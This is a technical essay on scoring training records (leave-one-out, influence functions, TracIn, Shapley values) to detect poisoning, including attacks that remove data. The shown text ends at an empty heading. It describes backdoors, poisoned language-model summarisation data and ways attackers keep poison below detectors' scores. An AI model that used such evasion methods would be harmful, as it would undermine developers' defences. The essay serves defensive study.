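# Data valuation as a defence against poisoning, and whether it detects removed data

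## Scoring training data and the two ways to tamper with it

Data valuation is a family of machine-learning methods that score each record in a training set by its contribution to a model's performance. Organisations use the scores to clean datasets, decide what data to collect next and set prices in data markets. Security researchers also use them against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to make the model go wrong in a way the attacker wants. Most poisoning research concerns attackers who add bad records, which a defender can then score, rank and discard. But an attacker can also do damage by removing good records or parts of them, and researchers have hardly tested whether scores help in that case.

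### Leave-one-out scoring

In supervised learning, a developer collects records that pair features with a known outcome, and a training algorithm picks the model parameters that best fit those pairs. Changing the records changes the best-fitting parameters, sometimes disproportionately. The German machine-learning organisation appliedAI describes results on real datasets in which dropping less than 1% of the records flips the sign of a regression coefficient. This can happen even with a well-chosen model and no outliers, if the effect under study is small compared with the noise in the data.

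To find out how good a model is, the developer keeps back a validation set: records with known outcomes that play no part in training. Write D for the training set and U(D) for the performance, on the validation set, of a model trained on D. U might be accuracy, the share of validation records that the model gets right. The simplest score for a record z is its leave-one-out value:

v(z) = U(D) − U(D without z)

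The developer trains on everything and measures U, then trains again without z and subtracts the new U from the first. The result is positive if z helped and negative if the model does better without it. Redundant or uninformative records tend to score near zero. Scoring n records takes n + 1 training runs, which is too slow for large models, so most practical methods approximate the calculation or replace it.

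Suppose a lender has records of four past loans. Borrowers with incomes of 20 and 30 thousand defaulted, and borrowers with incomes of 60 and 76 thousand repaid. The lender's model predicts that each new applicant will do what the past borrower with the closest income did, so the line between predicted default and predicted repayment is at 45 thousand, halfway between 30 and 60. The validation set holds five other borrowers, of whom three defaulted, on 22, 28 and 41 thousand, and two repaid, on 58 and 72 thousand. The model gets all five right. Without the record of the borrower on 30 thousand, the line falls to 40, the model gets the validation borrower on 41 wrong, and accuracy drops to 0.8, so that record scores +0.2. Removing any one of the other records leaves accuracy unchanged, so they each score zero.

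The table gives the same calculation for two tampered versions of the data. In the first, an attacker inserts a false record of a borrower on 42 thousand who repaid. In the second, the attacker removes the borrower on 30 thousand before the lender sees the data.

| Training record | Original data | False record inserted | Record dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, defaulted | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 30, defaulted | +0.2 | 0 | no score |
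| 42, repaid (false) | – | −0.2 | – |
| 60, repaid | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 76, repaid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on the validation set | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A record's score depends on the other records in the training set. The score of the borrower earning 30 thousand falls from +0.2 to zero once the false record is added, because the prediction for the validation borrower earning 41 thousand is now wrong with or without the 30 thousand record. Shapley values, which come from game theory, reduce this dependence by averaging a record's contribution over many subsets of the training set.

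### The discard defence

The standard way to turn scores into a defence, as Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, describe it, runs as follows:

1. The defender obtains a clean validation set and fixes a budget, the number of training records they are willing to lose.
2. They score every training record against the validation set.
3. They sort the records by score and discard from the bottom until they have spent the budget.
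4. They train the model on what is left.

*LAVA* (2023) scores records differently but also ranks them by value and removes the lowest. In the lender's case, a budget of one record is enough to undo the insertion. The false borrower has the lowest value, −0.2, and removing that record restores accuracy to 1.0.

According to appliedAI, no automatic rule tells the defender when to stop removing records, and a defender who keeps removing them and retraining until the result looks good ends up fitting the model to the evaluation data. The defender also uses the full removal budget whether or not anyone has attacked. Every dataset has lowest-scoring records, so their removal is not evidence of tampering.

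The need for clean validation data is more serious. The scores depend on the quality of the records used to compute U. If the defender draws the validation set from the same contaminated source as the training set, poisoned records may score as useful because they help to predict other poisoned records. In practice the defender needs a separate, perhaps small, set of data that the attacker could not reach.

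### Insertion attacks

An insertion attack adds records to the training set or alters records already there. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 100 papers on poisoning and sorts attackers' aims into three groups: lowering accuracy overall, making the model misclassify particular inputs, and planting a backdoor, a pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever it appears in an input. The survey writes the poisoned training set as D′ = D ∪ D_p, the clean records together with the poisoned ones, so in this notation an attack can only make the dataset bigger.

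Adding records is easy wherever a developer gathers data from strangers. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out that an attacker can post material on the public internet and wait for a developer to scrape it, without breaking into anything. Cinà and colleagues describe real cases in which users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive statements, and a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels under the label "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

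Altering existing records takes more access than adding new ones. The attacker might be an intruder with write permission on the database, or a dishonest worker at a data-labelling contractor. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* treats this as the less realistic threat, and suggests it better fits a data owner who alters their own data to stop other people from training on it. Whether the harmful record was added or altered, it is in the dataset when the defender scores it.

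### Removal attacks

A removal attack only takes data away, which can happen through value hiding, record dropping or malicious deletion requests. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) list elimination alongside injection and substitution as options for an attacker who can make up to k changes. Substitution belongs with the insertion attacks because it replaces a real record with a forged one that can be scored.

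Value hiding means blanking chosen entries of a record while keeping the record in the dataset. It makes most sense for an attacker who cannot forge data. In *Deception by Omission*, Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) imagine sensors that digitally sign their output before passing it to a data provider. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, so a provider who changes or invents a reading gets caught. The provider can still withhold readings. If the sensor signs each field separately, the provider can pass on the temperature and leave out the pressure, and every remaining signature will still be valid. Guidance issued by US government bodies in May 2025, available from both the NSA and the FBI's IC3, recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking for AI data, but a valid signature on one field does not show that the other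 fields arrived. When the attacker designs the pattern of blanks to steer the fitted model, the attack is called adversarial missingness.

Record dropping means removing whole records before the defender sees the dataset. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem as choosing at most k records to omit so that the trained model misclassifies one particular input while its overall accuracy stays almost the same. One of the paper's methods retrains the model without each record in turn to see which omission helps the attack most, which is leave-one-out scoring used by an attacker. Deng and colleagues give the example of a pharmaceutical institute that wants an irrelevant feature to look like a cause of a disease, to advertise a medicine. If such an institute also supplied the patient data, it could work towards that goal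 by leaving out some patients.

Deletion requests come after training. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand, under certain conditions, that an organisation erase their personal data. A developer may then use machine unlearning, updating the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on those records. A competitor who controls many user accounts could contribute ordinary data through all of them, wait for the developer to train a model, and then request the deletion of a carefully chosen part. The defender has seen the deleted records and may still have their old scores, whereas data removed by value hiding or record dropping never reached the defender.

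Removing data at random does little harm. Deng and colleagues explain that if the attacker picks records without looking at them, the rest are a smaller but still fair sample, and with enough data the model's error still shrinks towards zero. An attacker who can look at the data may instead delete every example that would have helped the model locate the boundary between two classes. The damage occurs because which records are missing depends on what they contained, and statisticians have long had terms for this kind of dependence.

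### Missing-data terms

The usual framework comes from the statistician Donald Rubin. Let X be the full data, X_obs the part the analyst can see, and R the pattern of gaps. *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the three cases with a file of job applicants in which some salaries are blank.

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** the gaps have nothing to do with the data, P(R | X) = P(R). An office loses some salary figures through clerical error.
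- **Missing at random (MAR):** the gaps depend only on what the analyst can see, P(R | X) = P(R | X_obs). Applicants with little experience leave the salary blank more often, and the file records their experience.
- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** the gaps depend on the hidden values themselves, even after the analyst takes everything visible into account. Applicants on low salaries keep quiet about them in the hope of a better offer.

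If an attacker chooses which values to hide based on the values themselves, the data is missing not at random. Koyuncu and colleagues (2024) cite a handbook's claim that 99% of analysts assume, directly or indirectly, that their data is missing at random. In general, an analyst cannot tell from the observed data alone which mechanism produced the gaps.

There are two standard remedies. In complete-case analysis the analyst discards every record that has a missing entry. In imputation the analyst fills each gap with an estimate, such as the mean of the values still present in the column. (More elaborate versions predict the missing entry from the record's other fields.)

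Suppose the attacker in the lender's example hides the income of the borrower on 30 thousand. Under complete-case analysis, the lender discards the whole record, which has the same effect as the attacker dropping it. Under mean imputation, the lender fills in 52, the average of 20, 60 and 76. The record now describes a borrower on 52 thousand who defaulted, and the line between default and repayment moves from 45 up to 56. All five validation borrowers are still classified correctly, and the filled-in record scores +0.2, tied for the highest value in the dataset, although it is the record that moved the line. After imputation, the defender is scoring a record that they partly made up. The numbers were chosen to produce this result, so they are not evidence about real data.

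### Detection, localisation and repair

Data valuation scores only the records that are present. After an insertion attack, the same scores can therefore suggest that something is wrong and identify the harmful records, which can be discarded to undo the damage. After a removal attack, the scores may help with one of these tasks but not the others, so it makes sense to consider detection, identification and repair separately.

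*Detection* means noticing that someone has tampered with the data. The defender needs a measure that distinguishes a tampered dataset from one with ordinary gaps. Removing a record can change the scores of nearby records. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) compares a fixed record's score with and without a particular nearby record in the training set, and uses such changes to infer whether a given record is in a dataset. However, this method requires a specific record to test, and a defender who has lost data will often not know which one to test. A careful attacker also tries to avoid detection. In Koyuncu and colleagues' 2023 formulation, the attacker limits the share of missing entries so that the analyst does not reject the dataset, and keeps the false model statistically close to the truth in case an auditor checks it against independent data.

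*Localisation* means naming the records responsible. For insertion, the answer is a list of rows. For value hiding, the blanks are visible, and the defender needs to identify the malicious ones. For record dropping, there is no row to name, so the defender can at best describe the kind of record that is missing. A low score can also mislead, as in the last column of the table, where the lowest-scoring record is the honest borrower on 60 thousand.

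*Repair* means recovering the model that the clean data would have given. The discard defence only removes data, so it cannot restore what the attacker removed. It might help by accident, if the records it discards offset the missing ones. The lender who discards the borrower on 60 thousand gets accuracy back to 1.0, but the line is now at 48 instead of 45, so applicants between those incomes get a different answer than they would have with the full data. Recovered accuracy is therefore not enough to show repair, especially since the attacks by Barash and by Koyuncu are both designed to leave accuracy nearly unchanged.

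There is little direct evidence on whether a defender with a clean validation set and a list of scores can detect, localise or repair each of the three forms of removal attack. In 2024 Koyuncu and colleagues wrote that no defence specific to adversarial missingness existed yet and that they knew of no valuation method for incompletely observed data. They instead ran existing scoring methods on the data after imputation, in what appears to be the only direct experiment. Barash and colleagues call record dropping immune to data sanitisation, the filtering of suspicious training records, because it introduces no new or modified data. Their argument rests on the definition of the attack, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. Most work on the scoring methods themselves tests other problems. *LAVA*, for example, is evaluated on backdoors, poisoning, noisy features, wrong labels and irrelevant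 data, and in all five tasks the offending record is present to be scored.

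## Influence functions against inserted poison

Influence functions estimate leave-one-out scores from a single trained model, without retraining it for each record. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s to find the observations that most affected a regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. Security researchers have since used them to trace a model's wrong answers back to poisoned records.

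### Estimating a removal without retraining

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on record z, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on that record. Training searches for the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over all n training records, in which each record has weight 1/n. Koh and Liang ask how θ̂ would move if the weight of one record z changed by a tiny amount ε, so that training minimised R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

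At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, so the new parameters θ′ must satisfy:

0 = ∇R(θ′) + ε ∇L(z, θ′)

Write Δ for the small move from θ̂ to θ′. The slope of R at θ′ is roughly its slope at θ̂, which is zero, plus HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. Ignoring terms that multiply two small quantities together leaves 0 ≈ HΔ + ε ∇L(z), and therefore:

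Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z altogether means setting ε = −1/n, which moves the parameters by (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z). Multiplying that move by the gradient of the loss on a test point gives the influence estimate:

change in test loss when z is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

On the right, ∇L(z) gives the strength and direction of z's pull on the parameters. H⁻¹ converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is small where the other records constrain them tightly and large where they don't. ∇L(test) converts the parameter change into a change in test loss, and the superscript T means the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry and summed. A positive result means the test loss would rise without z, so z was helping. The average of this estimate over a validation set approximates the leave-one-out value when U is the negative of the average validation loss.

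Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted to the records 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss (θ − x)²/2. The best fit is the mean, 4. The Hessian H is 1, and the gradient for a record x is 4 − x. For a test record of 2, the estimated change in test loss from removing the 10 is ¼ × 2 × (−6) = −3. Removing it would actually lower the mean to 2 and the test loss from 2 to 0, a change of −2. For the records 1, 2 and 3, the estimates are +1.5, +1.0 and +0.5, and the true changes are about +2.5, +1.6 and +0.7. The sizes are wrong because the estimate assumes a tiny change in weight, and each removal takes out a quarter of the data. The estimates still put the records in the right order, which is all a defender needs to discard from the bottom of a ranking.

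Every term in the formula comes from the model that the developer already has. H takes the most computation, because it has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by solving for H⁻¹ ∇L(test) once, using a method that only needs products of H with vectors. They then multiply the result by each training record's gradient.

The derivation assumes that R is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang tested a network with only 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, and added a small constant to the diagonal of H to stabilise the calculation. The predicted and actual changes in loss for the 100 most influential records had a correlation of 0.86, which is encouraging, though the network was small.

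Groups of records are a bigger problem when detecting poison. Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change to the training data, and Koh and Liang left open how to handle the removal of a whole subpopulation. Attackers usually insert many similar records. If one is removed, the others still have the intended effect, so each can look unimportant when scored alone.

Koh and Liang showed that influence scores can help clean mislabelled data. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the 4,147 emails used to train a spam filter, then ranked the emails by self-influence, the effect of each email on its own loss, which can be computed without a validation set. Checking them in that order found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking at random. However, randomly flipped labels are closer to clerical errors than to an attack by someone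 trying to avoid detection.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) avoids the Hessian by following the training process. In stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, the algorithm moves the parameters a small step of size η against one record's gradient. A step on record z lowers the test loss by about η ∇L(test) · ∇L(z), so learning from z also helps on the test point if the two gradients point in similar directions.

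The idealised TracIn score adds up the reductions in test loss over every step that used z. Summed over all the training records, these scores equal the total fall in test loss from the start of training to the end. Computing them would mean replaying the whole of training, so the practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals:

TracIn(z, test) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(test, θᵢ)

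where θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i. This is a rougher calculation than it looks. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the idealised score assumes that each step uses one record and plain gradient descent, which is unrealistic in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

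Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They changed the labels of 10% of the images to the incorrect class that a model scored highest. More than 80% of these images appeared in the top fifth of the TracIn self-influence ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions, which required too much computation to apply beyond the network's last layer.

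Leave-one-out scoring gives near copies values close to zero because they are redundant. TracIn instead measures what each record contributed during training, so two identical records can both score highly.

### Renormalised influence

Even so, TracIn can miss obvious poison. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trained networks to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, and added 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled as aeroplanes. The networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane, while networks trained without the added images classified new zeros at roughly chance level, so the 150 images were plainly responsible. Yet none of the four standard estimators tested, including TracIn and influence functions, consistently ranked those images among the five most influential for a new zero.

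The networks had learned the zeros too well. Their loss on these images was often several orders of magnitude below their loss on the photographs. A record with a tiny loss also has a tiny gradient, and both formulas multiply by that gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracIn's checkpoint formula, this gives a score they call GAS:

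GAS(z, test) = Σᵢ (ηᵢ / b) × cosine of the angle between ∇L(z, θᵢ) and ∇L(test, θᵢ)

where b is the number of records in each training step. The score ranked the zeros far better than any standard estimator did.

Their defence applies GAS to targeted attacks, which aim to make the model misclassify particular inputs. It works as follows:

1. For every test input that might be a target, the defender computes the GAS score of every training record.
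2. They convert these scores into anomaly scores by subtracting the median and dividing by a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort.
3. They rank the test inputs by how extreme their highest anomaly scores are. An ordinary input has many weak influences, whereas a target has an unusual number of very strong ones.
4. For the most suspicious misclassified input, they remove the training records with anomaly scores above a cutoff and retrain, repeating until the model stops making the suspect prediction.

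The procedure needs no clean validation set, and it replaces the fixed budget of the discard defence with a natural stopping point. Someone does have to recognise that the suspect prediction is wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it on four published attacks:

| Attack | Poisoned records | Success before clean-up | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recordings | 300 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
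| Backdoor in images | 150 | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Poisoned text | 50 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Poisoned images | 50 | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

Accuracy on clean data barely changed. The attacks' success on the targets under examination fell to zero, but the stopping rule guarantees this, so success on other inputs is more informative. After a clean-up based on one target, the speech backdoor's overall success fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%. These clean-ups started from a known target. In separate tests, the method found the targets almost perfectly for three of the attacks and usually ranked the right one first for the poisoned images.

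### Δ-Influence

Sometimes the defender has already seen the attack work, for example when a deployed model misread a stop sign. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) start from one affected test image and look for the training records that caused the error.

The defender first computes each training record's influence on the model's wrong prediction, then alters the test image by blurring it, rotating it or shifting its colours, pairs it with a randomly chosen label, and computes the influences again. A poisoned record trains the model to associate the attacker's pattern with the attacker's label, so its influence should fall sharply when the changes break that association. Clean records show no consistent change, but some lose influence by chance. The defender therefore repeats the comparison with many alterations and flags the records whose influence falls sharply in nearly all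 of them. The defender then retrains the model without the flagged records or removes their effect through machine unlearning.

Li and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. BadNet adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels. The frequency trigger does the same with an imperceptible pattern spread over the whole image. Witches' Brew makes imperceptible changes and leaves the labels correct. The researchers counted a defence as successful if the attack worked on fewer than 5% of affected test images after retraining. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six combinations of attack and dataset. EK-FAC, which approximates influence functions for large networks, succeeded in three with its scores used directly. Δ-Influence computes its own influences with EK-FAC, so the gain comes from comparing scores before and after the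 alterations.

Both methods also discard clean data. With the frequency trigger on CIFAR-100, Δ-Influence found all 125 poisoned images, but only 2.9% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so about 4,200 of the nearly 50,000 clean images were lost. EK-FAC's precision was even lower, at 0.9%. On Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs, both methods removed the BadNet attack, but EK-FAC left the model less accurate, at 68.7% compared with 79.7% after Δ-Influence.

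A known poisoned training image is a less reliable starting point for the clean-up than an affected test image. When Li and colleagues started from a poisoned image in the Witches' Brew attack, the clean-up stopped the attack completely on CIFAR-100, but the attack still worked every time on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to poisoned records influencing one another less than they jointly influence the prediction they were made to change.

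### Poisoned summarisation data

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) also apply influence-based detection to language models in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. They consider a developer who fine-tunes a model, training it further on a small specialised dataset, so that it can summarise documents. An attacker has inserted documents paired with bad summaries into that dataset. The summaries reverse the document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or skew how a demographic group appears, and the model learns to do the same.

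The defender fine-tunes the model on the suspect data and uses DataInf, another approximation to influence functions, to compute each pair's influence on 1,000 clean documents. Automatic checks then search the 20% of pairs with the largest influence, whether helpful or harmful, for the expected kinds of damage, such as a hostile summary of a favourable document. Finally, the defender uses gradient ascent, a form of machine unlearning, to increase the model's loss on the flagged pairs, which is the reverse of ordinary training.

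Across nine models and six datasets with 10% of the pairs poisoned, the top 20% of pairs by influence contained 71% to 86% of the poison. A random 20% of pairs would contain about 20% of the poison, so influence is a useful first filter. After the checks, 86% to 96% of flagged pairs were poisoned. The reported recall, the share of poison found, is 84% to 94%. In most cases that is higher than the share of poison that reached the checks, so it probably counts only the poison in the top 20%. If so, the defence found roughly 60% to 80% of all the poison.

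Gradient ascent undid 85.3% of the attacks' effects on average, with little loss in summary quality. Retraining without the flagged pairs undid 100%. The paper claims its method needs four to six times less compute than retraining, but its timings do not support this for the smaller models, since computing influence took 14 minutes and unlearning another 14, while retraining took about 18. For larger models, computing influence took about three hours and retraining took several.

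The test may also overstate how well the detector works. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* takes its sentiment and toxicity attacks from earlier work, probably *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024), in which the attacker uses a method inspired by DataInf to choose influential records to poison. If so, the poisoned records were selected for high influence, which is also what the detector looks for.

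A second defence in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* works without the training data. It makes small changes to the opening sentences of documents and measures how often the model then leaves those sentences out of its summaries. The changes affected poisoned models much more than clean ones. The test can reveal that a model has a problem, but not which records caused it.

### Partial removal and evasion

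An attack can still succeed after most of the poison is removed. Li and colleagues' clean-up of Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 caught only 19.4% of the poisoned images, yet the attack's success rate fell to zero. When they instead removed the other 80.6%, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that a few images caused nearly all of the attack's effect. The smaller group was clearly enough to sustain the attack, but its removal may not be the only reason the attack failed, because the successful clean-up also discarded about 2,800 unpoisoned images.

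The frequency trigger, by contrast, survived unless the defender removed nearly all of its poison, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which BadNet survived the removal of a random half. A defender who does not know which attack they face therefore cannot tell from the number of poisoned records found whether the model is safe. They have to retrain the model and test it on affected inputs.

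Attackers can also manipulate the scores. Koh and Liang showed that attackers can use the influence formula to work out how to alter a training image to do the most damage. Targeting one test image at a time, they flipped the model's answer on 57% of the images they targeted by making changes too small to see in a single training image out of 1,800.

An attacker who expects an influence-based defence can try to make poison that works but is hard to detect. Hammoudeh and Lowd simulated this by redesigning the image-poisoning attack to keep the poison's GAS scores low. The quality of the poison ranking fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect, and the defence still corrected the targets' predictions. But in three of the four class pairs, more than 60% of the poison remained in the dataset when the clean-up stopped. They acknowledge that their defence may fail if the attack uses very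 few records, makes up a large share of the data (they suggest 10%), or succeeds with records no more influential than clean ones.

Thota and Nilizadeh tried a simpler evasion, spreading the poison evenly across high, medium and low influence, which cut recall from 90.4% to 73.8%. The effect on repair is unclear, because the paper's results table lists 89.2% recovery for this attack while its introduction gives 78% to 82% for adaptive attacks in general. They suggest that a defender without clean validation data could build a validation set from low-influence records, but this attack would put a third of the poison among those records. A 2026 study reports that poison in language-model training data survived 11 data-level defences.

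Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that an attacker could exploit the clean-up by inserting records designed to make the defender delete too much good data. They suggest a cap on deletions, beyond which a person investigates.

### Dependence on records that are present

All three ways of tracing poison to particular records work only if the responsible records are in the dataset and their influence is distinctive. Koh and Liang tested a case where the relevant records had been removed, though their aim was to show how to debug a model and no attacker was involved. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Before training, they deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, so three of the remaining four had been. The model misclassified many children in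 the test set.

Koh and Liang picked one of those misclassified children at random and computed the influence of every training record on the prediction. The four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else, so the scores did identify the part of the data with the problem. But the three that scored as harmful were genuine records of readmitted children, and a defender following the ranking would have discarded them. If the researchers had deleted all 24 children, there would have been no child's record left to score.

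## Shapley values against inserted poison

Leave-one-out scores and influence functions can miss a poisoned record when similar ones remain in the dataset. Shapley values also count what a record adds to smaller datasets, including ones that contain none of the similar records. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort, and researchers began applying them to training data in 2019.

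### The formula and its properties

Suppose the training records join an empty dataset one at a time in random order, and the developer retrains the model and measures its performance U after each arrival. A record's Shapley value is the average change in U when it joins, taken over every possible order. For a training set D of n records, this is the same as:

φ(z) = (1/n) Σ [U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

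The sum covers every subset S of D that leaves out z. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of these subsets of size |S|, so the formula averages z's contribution within each size and then across sizes. Leave-one-out scoring uses only the largest subset, which contains every record except z.

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, list the properties that only this formula has in combination:

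- The values of all the records add up to U(D), the performance of the model trained on everything, provided that an empty training set is worth 0.
- Two records that would add the same amount to every subset get the same value.
- A record that never changes U gets zero.
- If U is the sum of several measures, such as correctness on each validation point, a record's value is the sum of its values under each measure.

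These properties were meant to divide a buyer's payment fairly among the people who supply data, such as patients who upload their medical records. None of them guarantees that an attacker's record will score below an honest one.

An exact calculation needs U for all 2ⁿ subsets of the training set. With only 30 records, that is more than a billion training runs.

### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, call the Shapley value of a training record its Data Shapley value and estimate it by sampling. Their main method, Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, works as follows:

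1. Shuffle the training records.
2. Add them to an empty dataset one at a time, retrain after each addition, and credit each record with the change in U.
3. Once U is within a small tolerance of U(D), stop retraining and credit the remaining records in that shuffle with zero.
4. Repeat with new shuffles until the average credit for each record settles.

Stopping early loses little accuracy because adding one more record to a large dataset usually changes performance very slightly. Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance by checking how much U varies when they resample the validation records, so the method skips only changes too small to distinguish from noise. They also propose a faster version, Gradient Shapley, for models that learn by gradient descent. It passes once through each shuffle, takes one training step per record, and credits the record with the resulting change in performance.

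Sampling still takes a lot of computation. Under Jia and colleagues' worst-case bound, with 1,000 records and U as accuracy, guaranteeing that every estimate is within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence takes about 2,100 shuffles, or 2.1 million training runs. An error of 0.1 would still be too large to rank records whose values add up to at most 1. In practice, estimates converge much sooner than the bound suggests, but Jia, Wu and colleagues, in *Scalability vs. Utility* (2021), found that Ghorbani and Zou's methods could handle only about 1,000 records, and only with simple models.

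### KNN-Shapley

A K-nearest-neighbour classifier (KNN) labels an input by looking up the K most similar training records. The lender in the earlier example used one with K = 1. Jia and colleagues showed that a developer can compute exact Shapley values for these models without retraining.

Take one validation point and number the training records from 1, the nearest to it, to n, the farthest. Let mᵢ be 1 if record i has the same label as the validation point and 0 if not. U is the number of correctly labelled records among the K nearest, divided by K. With at least K records in the training set, the values are:

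φₙ = mₙ / n

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + [(mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁) / K] × [min(K, i) / i]

The calculation starts from the farthest record and works inwards. Adjacent records in the ordering have different values only if their labels differ. In that case, swapping one for the other changes U by 1/K, but only when fewer than K nearer records have already joined. The factor min(K, i)/i is the probability that this condition holds in a random joining order.

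The developer repeats the calculation for each validation point and averages the results. Sorting the training records by distance takes most of the computation. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on datasets of up to ten million records and found that the exact algorithm was up to a thousand times faster than sampling.

A developer training another kind of model can still use KNN as a stand-in for scoring the data. *Scalability vs. Utility* does this for images by running each one through an existing neural network and measuring distances between the lists of numbers, called embeddings, that the network produces. The results remain true Shapley values only if the network was trained on a different dataset. In a defence, this also means the poison cannot influence which images count as similar.

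*A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) corrects the definition of U. The original divides by K even when a subset holds fewer than K records, which understates the accuracy of small subsets. It also gives an empty training set a value of 0, although random guessing between C classes would be right 1/C of the time. The corrected version takes no longer to compute and was better at finding mislabelled records on most of the datasets tested. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* counts every neighbour within a fixed distance instead of the K nearest, which removes the need for sorting, and judges data quality about as well as KNN-Shapley. Koyuncu and colleagues also tried KNN-Shapley, among other methods, on data with hidden values.

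### Insertion and dropping in a worked example

Suppose a model uses only the nearest neighbour, and the validation set is one point labelled A. An empty training set is worth 0. The clean training set has four records, labelled A, A, B and B from nearest to farthest from the validation point. The attacker either inserts a B record closer to that point than any other record, or drops both A records.

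| Training record, nearest first | Clean data | B record inserted | Both A records dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (inserted) | – | −2/3 | – |
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | no score |
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | no score |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, equal to U(D) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the clean data, whichever A record joins first raises U from 0 to 1. Each A record joins first in half of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Leave-one-out scoring would give all four records zero, because either A record can replace the other.

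The inserted record lowers U from 1 to 0 if at least one A record has joined before it, which happens in two thirds of orders. An A record now gets credit only if it joins before the other A record and the inserted one, which happens in one third. The inserted record therefore has the lowest score, and discarding it makes the model predict A again.

If the attacker inserts two copies of the B record instead, leave-one-out gives every record zero, since removing one copy leaves the other in place. The Shapley values of the copies are −1/4 each, still the lowest in the dataset, so a defender with a budget of two can find and remove both. But this advantage shrinks as the attacker adds copies. With ten, each copy's value is only −1/60. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* notes that a record with many duplicates will probably have a lower value. But duplicating a harmful record raises its value towards zero,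 where ordinary records are.

When the attacker drops both A records, the two remaining records score zero, and the model predicts B whichever of them the defender discards. The scores give no sign of the missing records. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) describes Data Shapley's restriction to one fixed dataset as a fundamental limitation. The distributional version averages a record's value over datasets drawn from the same underlying population. In principle, this could value a record absent from the training set, but the defender would need to know what the untampered population looks like.

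The total falls from 1 to 0 in both attacks, but the total is the model's performance on the validation set, which the defender can measure without computing Shapley values. To recognise the fall as harm, the defender needs a validation set that covers the inputs the attacker is targeting. They also need an earlier or expected total to compare with, because a total of 0 could otherwise mean that the problem is hard. Even with both, they can miss a removal. If the attacker drops only one A record, the total stays at 1 and the other A record's value rises from 1/2 to 1, which only someone with the old scores would notice.

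Wang and Jia's correction would make an empty training set worth 1/2 here, since there are two classes. Every score in a column would fall by the same amount, so the rankings wouldn't change. But the two records left after the dropping attack would score −1/4 each, so a defender who deletes every record with a negative value would delete all the remaining data.

### Mislabelled and noisy records

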